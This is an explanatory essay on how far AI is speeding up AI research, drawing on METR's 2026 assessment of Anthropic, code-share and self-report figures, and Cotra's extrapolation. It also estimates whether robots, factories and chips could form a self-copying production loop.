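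The estimate covers only the postponed training run. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would slow the research itself. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and a company can lose much of its lead in six weeks even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

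Amodei also proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, which would set a legal minimum for the time between generations. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. Larsen and Dean, also of the AI Futures Project, prefer to limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into capabilities research, and suggest a cap of 15% in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). The project estimates that these measures would have a far larger effect than the postponed run.

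| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
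| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | about a year |

A 14-day wait slows the loop more than a single six-week delay because it applies to every generation. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considers a takeoff that needs six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six of 60 days would total almost a year. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with the shorter wait and 126 days later with the longer one. These delays are shorter than the total waiting time because research continues during each wait with the previous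 model, which is only slightly worse.

All these figures come from the same family of models and share its assumptions, so they are not independent evidence. In these models, a cap on computing power has the larger effect because it reduces the chips available both for running AI researchers and for their experiments. With less of both, research slows down whether the two are substitutes or complements.

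## What has been measured inside AI companies

Until late 2026, most public evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research came from AI companies. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a much closer outside look, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason.

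### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on the company's records of their performance.

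METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It dated unreleased models by when most employees could use them, then compared the trend since October 2025 with the earlier trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the new pace as about 29 points a year, which makes the earlier pace about 15.

| What METR looked at | Pace since October 2025 compared with the earlier pace |
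|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| All the evidence, including what METR can't publish | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, but the choice of scale affects the result at least as much. An index like AECI must assume how tasks are spread between easy and hard, which determines how many points a model gains by solving slightly harder tasks. Different assumptions produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

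METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 is probably an underestimate. The comparison period also matters, because Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a while before late 2025. If its normal pace was 18 points a year, 29 points a year would be only 1.6 times as fast. Most, but not all, of METR's team settled on "about twice".

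These figures apply to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Much of a researcher's work is harder to grade, such as deciding whether an experiment is worth running or whether a strange result is a bug. METR therefore has much better evidence about narrow capabilities than about broad ones. Even narrow capabilities are getting harder to measure, because a model that already solves nearly every task in a benchmark has little room to score higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in METR's tests of public models.

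### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. If the pace has risen only 1.4-fold, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast.

The team was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation to AI, was not the cause. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. METR thinks that factors other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025 and that AI had become the main factor by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

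So far, AI mostly helps people do research. The Associated Press reported that METR believes AI can't yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against the view that extra thinking is already useless without more chips. But Anthropic's supply of chips was growing, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

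### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could tell readers where the removals affected its conclusions, but not what the evidence was. The missing material includes details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress, which outsiders would need to calculate the returns to research.

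Bot Mutiny also mentions two facts that affect how far to trust the assessment. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

Still, METR's access revealed information that had not been public. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of a speed-up of just below two times, and Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators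 in that version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public version of the report understated the acceleration of R&D.

### Anthropic's own figures

In June, before METR's visit, Anthropic published its own figures in *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. OpenAI's president gave the same share for OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*. People still have to review much of this code, and at Anthropic this review has become a new bottleneck.

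Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure.

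Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weaker model's own performance and the stronger model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

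To test judgement more directly, Anthropic identified 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, about five months later, 64% of the time.

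Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had made mistakes, so this result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong in one decision out of ten, a model that won 64% of those cases and 20% of the rest would have the better idea about 24% of the time. The improvement between models is better evidence because every model faced the same 129 moments, though a judge from the same family may favour Claude's way of working.

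### Why code and self-reports overstate progress

Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic, between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, meant for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the rest of the job is no faster than before, the simplest model puts their total output at

$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

times its old level. This hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If it can't, researchers will have spent less of their time coding, so AI must have made coding far more than eight times as fast to produce that much code. The time they saved would have gone into the rest of the job. If extra code is a good substitute, researchers will have spent more time on it, and a smaller speed-up explains the same amount. For a wide range of assumptions, the answer stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

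Research also needs computing power, so Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the overall speed of research scales with labour to the power of 0.55. The table also shows the results if AI uses 1.83 times as many lines of code for the same job, a very uncertain estimate from METR's 2025 trial.

| | Lines of code taken at face value | AI code 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times | 4.4 times |
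| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | about 2 times |
| Overall speed of research | 1.8 times | about 1.5 times |

So an eightfold rise in code is compatible with research moving only one and a half times as fast. The speedup could be even smaller if the extra code includes work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Kwa's examples of such work at METR include a tool for visualising a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one check. But AI probably helps with more than code, which would make the speedup larger. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

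Staff give higher numbers when asked to estimate their own gains. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees reported in March was the median answer in a poll of 130 people on its research teams. By October, employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated the gain from the best internal model at about twelvefold.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would leave Anthropic as well off as if it had no AI but its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood's author considered a gain that large very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

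The best-known reason to distrust such reports is a trial METR ran in early 2025. METR randomly chose which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Part of the slowdown came from inexperience with AI, and the models were much weaker than today's, so we can't infer much from the trial about how useful AI is now. It is still good evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI is helping them.

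METR could not run a newer trial of the same kind to settle the matter, because developers had become too unwilling to work without AI. In a later survey, engineers and researchers reported that AI made them about twice as productive, a figure that again relies on their own impressions.

### Spending and discoveries

OpenAI's figures measure how much its researchers use AI. Besides reporting the hundredfold rise in the share of research computing power that goes to internal coding, the company has published a chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. According to Willison (2026), that spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that the last jump came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

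AI probably helps the researchers, or they wouldn't use so much of it, but none of these figures measures how much more they discover. A company's spending on agents can quadruple because the agents have become more useful, because they cost more to run, or because the company has stopped rationing them.

In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tried to measure discoveries directly, using every public series they could find. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that the discovery of security vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and mathematical discovery somewhat. Optimisations, such as faster algorithms, showed no dramatic acceleration.

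Optimisations are the closest of the three to algorithmic efficiency, so they matter most for the research loop. But AI companies also have the most reason to keep these discoveries secret, and the series includes only public ones. The mathematics result is probably out of date, since OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem a month later.

### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) draws on the assessment to argue that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

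Suppose better methods and extra training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. To double the total to four units while training compute still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, tripling the progress from better methods requires nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times and raises it to perhaps ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster.

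She notes that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain staff reported. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence. The answer also depends strongly on the starting estimate. If the overall pace has risen only 1.4-fold, the same steps give a labour gain of a little over threefold.

Cotra then argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If the past year's progress doubled the pace, and the same amount of progress always doubled it again, growth could be hyperbolic, with all later doublings occurring within a single year. This requires each gain in ability to speed up research by as much as the last one did, even though ideas get harder to find and experiments and training take time.

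METR's data do not show whether that is happening. Its main analysis compares two straight lines, one before October 2025 and one after. If progress has followed the second line, it sped up once and has been steady since. A year of noisy scores is not enough to distinguish a straight line from one that curves gently upward.

Cotra's argument implies, however, that AI has to help more every month even to keep progress steady at the new pace, if ideas are getting harder to find and the number of human researchers grows no faster than before.

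Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also accepts that the acceleration is real, and puts it several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The acceleration was larger than some well-informed people had expected; Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is a doubling plausibly due to AI. Cotra thinks the company has crossed it, and Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently" do so.

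### One jump or a faster trend

The recent speed of AI progress may partly reflect a one-time gain rather than a lasting change. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a commentary on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, predicts that progress will slow down again in 2026 or 2027. It attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which used to get very little of the companies' computing power. If a company raises that share from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning gets 50 times as much computing power even if the total doesn't grow. The share can then at most double, so the company can't get another increase that large by shifting computing power.

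METR's finding about training compute counts against a simple version of this explanation, in which total compute suddenly grew faster, but compute could still have shifted from one kind of training to another within the same total. The assessment's main reason for expecting the new pace to last is that the newer unreleased models also fit it. Mowshowitz grants that, from the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Mythos and no change in the trend afterwards. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made a single jump much less plausible.

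The two explanations can also be combined. dprkay found that the same scores fit a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Epoch AI found a similar pattern across the industry on three of its four measures of AI progress, with reasoning models bringing both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as other models'. So some of the doubling may be temporary, but most of these analyses still show a real increase in the pace.

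### Faster, but not yet self-sustaining

A lasting increase would still not show that AI progress could keep accelerating by itself, without more staff or computing power, because both were growing during the two periods METR compared at Anthropic. Kwa puts the growth in AI computing power at about threefold a year. By the formula he cites, that would multiply the total input to research by about 1.6 each year, even with the same number of people and no better AI.

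The twelvefold gain from the October polls is probably too high, but it allows a rough check against the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Under Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, reaching that threshold requires each index point to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 29 points in the year before the polls. If the staff were right, and AI had given them no help a year earlier, a twelvefold improvement over those 29 points is about 9% per point. The loop would then have been well short of the threshold, if AECI points are worth about as much as Epoch's.

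That calculation assumes returns to research of about one, and returns of 1.8 would be enough to reverse the result. Some newer estimates of algorithmic progress imply returns that high. Anthropic's estimates could narrow the range considerably, but they are among the figures the company removed from METR's assessment.

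## Whether factories, robots and chips can form a loop of their own

AI could speed up growth even if the research loop never runs away. The production loop, in which machines help to make more machines, needs no new ideas, because machines that can make complete copies of themselves will multiply even if nobody improves their design.

### How fast machines can copy themselves

The speed of the loop depends on how long the machines take to build an equivalent set. Suppose an island's robots, mines, power plants and factories need two years to make a second set. If the second set starts work only when it is complete, output doubles every two years and grows 32-fold in ten. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, it helps to make the rest, and the doubling time falls to about 17 months.

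Not all output can go into new machines, and old machines wear out. If the machines take $T$ years to make their own equivalent, the owners reinvest a share $s$ of the output and a share $d$ of the machines wears out each year, the growth rate is

$$g = \frac{s}{T} - d$$

and the doubling time is $\ln 2 / g$. The table uses a $T$ of two years and a $d$ of 5%.

| Share of output reinvested | Growth rate | Doubling time |
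|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | 1.5 years |
| Half | 20% | 3.5 years |
| A quarter | 7.5% | 9 years |
| A tenth | 0% | never |

The formula treats the machines as one uniform mass, but a single part that is hard to copy can slow all the others. One candidate is the lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon. If everything else doubled every year while the number of lithography machines grew by 20% a year, after five years the island would have 32 times as many factories and robot bodies but could make only about 2.5 times as many chips. Engineers could redesign the robots to need fewer or simpler chips. If they couldn't, most of the new robots would stand idle, and the whole loop would grow only as fast as the number of lithography machines.

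### A doubling every year

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimate how fast the loop could run. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. With existing physical technology and AI that can do all cognitive work, they estimate that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. Microscopic machines might eventually do so in days or weeks, but that estimate relies partly on how fast living things reproduce, and nobody has built such a machine.

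Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used government statistics to reach a similar figure for robot factories in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes the electricity, ore and machining needed to make aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy with these requirements can grow if it makes all its own inputs.

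Binder applied this method to the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and replaced human workers with robots and chips that the economy also has to produce. Output then doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction time is included. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of total output.

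Today's economy grows far more slowly mainly because it has no use for so many factories. People consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If companies built twice as many factories, there would be nobody to staff the additional ones. Robots would remove that limit, so far more output could go into expansion. Binder finds that output would double every 20 months even if the owners reinvested only half of it.

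Binder's calculation assumes no new technology, so it would hold even if ideas became impossibly hard to find. But it does assume AI that can do all the work needed in production, including physical work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled work since the 1940s. This is a reasonable argument about control, but the people operating those machines already knew how objects behave when pushed or dropped, and an AI would have to learn that too.

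The tables also give averages for whole industries, so they show how much a chip factory spends on equipment but not whether the makers of one particular machine could double their production in a year. The estimate is therefore closer to an upper limit on how fast an economy could grow once it had solved its supply problems than to a forecast.

Binder also modelled the transition from today's economy. Total output takes several years to double because there are few robots at first and few machine tools to make them. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Minerals don't stop the expansion, because mining is only about 1% of output, but cheap oil runs out once the economy has grown severalfold. If countries also gave up fossil fuels, output would double about every two years rather than every year.

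Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes the robot works around the clock, at human speed, on jobs somebody would otherwise pay a person to do. If it replaced one person working 40 hours a week, it would take almost six months. Neither figure measures how long it takes to make another robot. A very short payback time would attract a lot of investment, but the investors would still have to wait for factories and parts.

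### Loops that are too weak alone

The production loop and the research loop can also strengthen each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with two kinds of feedback: research in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth speeds up without limit if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

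An example with made-up numbers shows how two feedback loops that would each fade alone can together produce runaway improvement. Each 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.7% improvement in software and 0.4% in hardware. Each 1% improvement in hardware leads to a further 0.5% improvement in both. The table shows the effects of a single 1% improvement in software, round by round.

| Round | Software, without hardware feedback | Software, with both loops | Hardware, with both loops |
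|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.40% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 0.69% | 0.48% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 0.72% | 0.52% |
| 4 | 0.24% | 0.76% | 0.55% |

By the ninth round, the gain in software is larger than the one that started the process. In general, if $a$ and $d$ are the strengths of two loops that would fade alone, and $b$ and $c$ are the strengths of the links between them, the gains grow when

$$bc > (1-a)(1-d)$$

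Here $bc$ is 0.20 and the right-hand side is 0.15. An estimate of the research loop alone, such as Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56, could therefore be correct without ruling out a runaway through hardware. But designing and making new chips takes years, so such a runaway would start much more slowly than one in software.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. The 5% is modest, but full automation of software research is a strong assumption, because whether and when it will happen is a large part of the dispute. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent runaway growth if machines take over tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's history of automation suggests that machines have not taken over tasks that fast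 in the past.

Automating production might affect the economy more than automating research, even though the production loop is the slower of the two. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic literature, concludes that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines, while automating research alone might not. This fits Binder's result, which requires no research.

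### Five million robots

The number of robots in factories is growing steadily, but far too slowly to double every year. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, the number of industrial robots in use rose by 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots in 2025, but the total grew by less than that, which suggests that nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

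The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reports that 542,000 robots were installed worldwide in 2024. China installed 354,000 of them, almost 60,000 more than in its previous record year, and accounted for practically the whole worldwide increase. Elsewhere, growth in countries such as the United States and India only made up for declines in Japan, Germany and other countries. If better AI were already making robots much more useful everywhere, we would expect installations to rise in most industrial countries.

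The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that growth rate, about 7% a year, installations would double in ten years. Forecasts like this mostly extend existing trends, so they would miss a sudden improvement in what robots can do, but they show that robot makers are not planning for one.

Even in the most automated countries, factories have many more workers than robots. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* reports the federation's November figures for robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees.

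| | Robots per 10,000 employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 9 |
| Singapore | 873 | 11 |
| Germany | 469 | 21 |
| Japan | 452 | 22 |
| United States | 323 | 31 |
| China | 193 | 52 |
| World | 152 | 66 |

*Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, from the International Federation of Robotics, gives the world average robot density for the previous year as 132. A rise from 132 to 152 is 15%, but the number of robots rose by only 9%, so some of the increase must come from lower employment or changes in how statisticians count employees. The figures also don't measure how much work each robot does. A welding robot in a car factory may do the work of several people, while another may be idle for most of the day because it has no parts to weld.

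### Factories without people

A few factories can already run for a while with nobody inside. The best-known example belongs to Fanuc, a Japanese company whose robots have been making other robots since the early 2000s. The factory can reportedly run unattended for up to 30 days. This is a small production loop, but it covers only the last steps of making a robot. Other companies supply the metal, electronics and power, and people return to maintain the machines and change what they make. After more than 20 years, the number of robots Fanuc makes still depends on customer orders.

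Tesla found the remaining tasks hard to automate. In 2018, it tried to assemble its Model 3 car with far more automation than was usual in the industry, and fell badly behind its production targets. It then removed a complicated network of conveyor belts and gave more of the work to people. That April, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "humans are underrated" and that the excessive automation had been a mistake.

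The main change since then is in how engineers control robots. Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. A part that arrived slightly bent or out of place could stop the line. Developers now train robots on recordings of people operating them by remote control, and the resulting systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Older robots handled such soft, irregular objects badly. But a factory needs robots to do this work at high speed with very few failures, and a successful demonstration is weak evidence that they can.

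### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots would help close the loop because they could take over jobs designed for people without anyone rebuilding the factory. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. If that continued, they would make about 75 million in 2031.

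Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend. Doubling is much easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and most customers buy humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. One American factory, Agility's RoboFab, makes 150 to 500 a year and has a stated target of 10,000. The growth so far is therefore evidence that people want to experiment with humanoids, not that humanoids are replacing workers or making more humanoids.

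To see how fast production could rise if the robots became useful, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier emergencies.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.6 times | 4.5 times |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.7 times |
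| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7 times |

Production of fighter planes was doubling about every eight months, faster than anything in Binder's automated economy. Governments paid for the planes, and car factories switched to making military vehicles and equipment, but no machine was copying itself. Growth of this kind ends when there are no factories left to convert or the government stops paying, whereas a production loop would create its own capacity for the next doubling. So even a very fast rise in robot production would not by itself show that such a loop existed.

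Denain and Rivière then worked out what would limit production if robots became much more useful at the end of 2027. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money isn't a constraint, and usually more than two years in the West, though converting a Western car factory can take only six months. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid in their calculation needs six reducers of one common type. The world makes about three million of those a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if nothing else used them.

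Reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips. Their makers work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms, so production could plausibly rise 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. Denain and Rivière think that, with enough new factories, companies could be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. More dexterous hands would make this harder. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if other companies copied that design, the number of reducers needed per robot could triple or more.

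The calculation assumes that people run the factories. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 staff in total. If one robot could do one worker's job, about 1% of a year's production could replace them all. These final-assembly workers are not the main obstacle to faster copying, because it would be much harder to replace everyone who makes the gears, mines the metal, builds the power plants and does the repairs. Replacing workers also would not shorten the wait for new machinery unless robots could build and install it faster.

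### Chips and data centres

Computing power is growing much faster than the number of industrial robots. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. The figure includes both the increase in the number of chips and the improvements in each chip. In 2023, growth had been roughly sixfold. A strengthening production loop would tend to speed up growth, so this slowdown is some evidence that no such loop is driving chip supply yet, although growth was bound to slow from such an extreme rate.

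Most of this growth comes from companies spending more money. Cunningham and colleagues include an economic loop in one of their models, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more computing power and data. Measuring how much of the growth such a loop explains requires separating the chips' earnings from money from other sources. A company might own $100 billion worth of chips that earn $30 billion a year after running costs. If it expands to $250 billion worth within a year, those earnings cover $30 billion of the expansion, and the remaining $120 billion comes from investors, lenders or the company's other businesses. If that outside money stopped, the stock of chips would grow by at most 30% a year instead of 150%.

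Even if the chips earned enough to pay for all their successors, people would still be making them. The economic loop would be strong but not automated, and it could grow only as fast as human workers, chip factories and power plants allowed. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of electricity or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, may hold back computing power. Electricity seems a particularly likely limit, since generation takes about four years to double even in Binder's transition, where AI can do any job.

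The public can also slow the loop down. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Binder expects local restrictions to move construction elsewhere rather than stop it, because places that allowed automated industry would become much richer than their neighbours. That may be true in the long run, but a company that has to find another site also needs a new power connection and new permits. A loop that is supposed to double every year would fall behind schedule if it met many such delays.

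### What a closed loop would look like

A partly closed loop can produce a large burst of growth and then stop. If people still have to do a share $h$ of the tasks, and all displaced workers can move to those tasks, output can grow by a factor of $1/h$ before the economy runs out of workers.

| Share of tasks that still need people | Growth before workers run out |
|---|---|
| Half | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
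| 5% | 20 times |
| 1% | 100 times |

Binder uses the 5% case to argue that a few tasks that are hard to automate would matter little, since people would probably have found a way to automate them by the time the economy had grown 20-fold. The argument works best for simple tasks. If the remaining 5% required people who could repair a lithography machine, former shop assistants could not learn the work within a year or two, and growth would stop much earlier.

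Robots already weld, machine and assemble parts for other robots, AI helps programmers write software, and the earnings from AI pay for some of the next chips. People still design and build nearly all the factories, connect them to power, install the machinery and deal with whatever goes wrong. The statistics on robots are consistent with ordinary investment, most of the growth in installations comes from one country, and humanoids are still a tiny part of the workforce. The loop therefore still has many gaps, and the evidence that it could double output every year comes from models of an economy with no such gaps.

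The hours of human work needed per robot, chip or power plant would be a better measure of progress than the number of robots. This measure would have to include suppliers' hours, because a company can make its own factory look automated by buying parts that people made elsewhere. If a robot maker and its suppliers doubled their output every year with the same number of workers, the hours per robot would halve every year. Keeping this up for several years, without a growing supply of outside money, would be strong evidence that the loop had closed. An earlier sign would be robots building and equipping a new robot factory in much less than the six to nine months that the fastest human crews need, because the machines would then be shortening the time they take to copy themselves.
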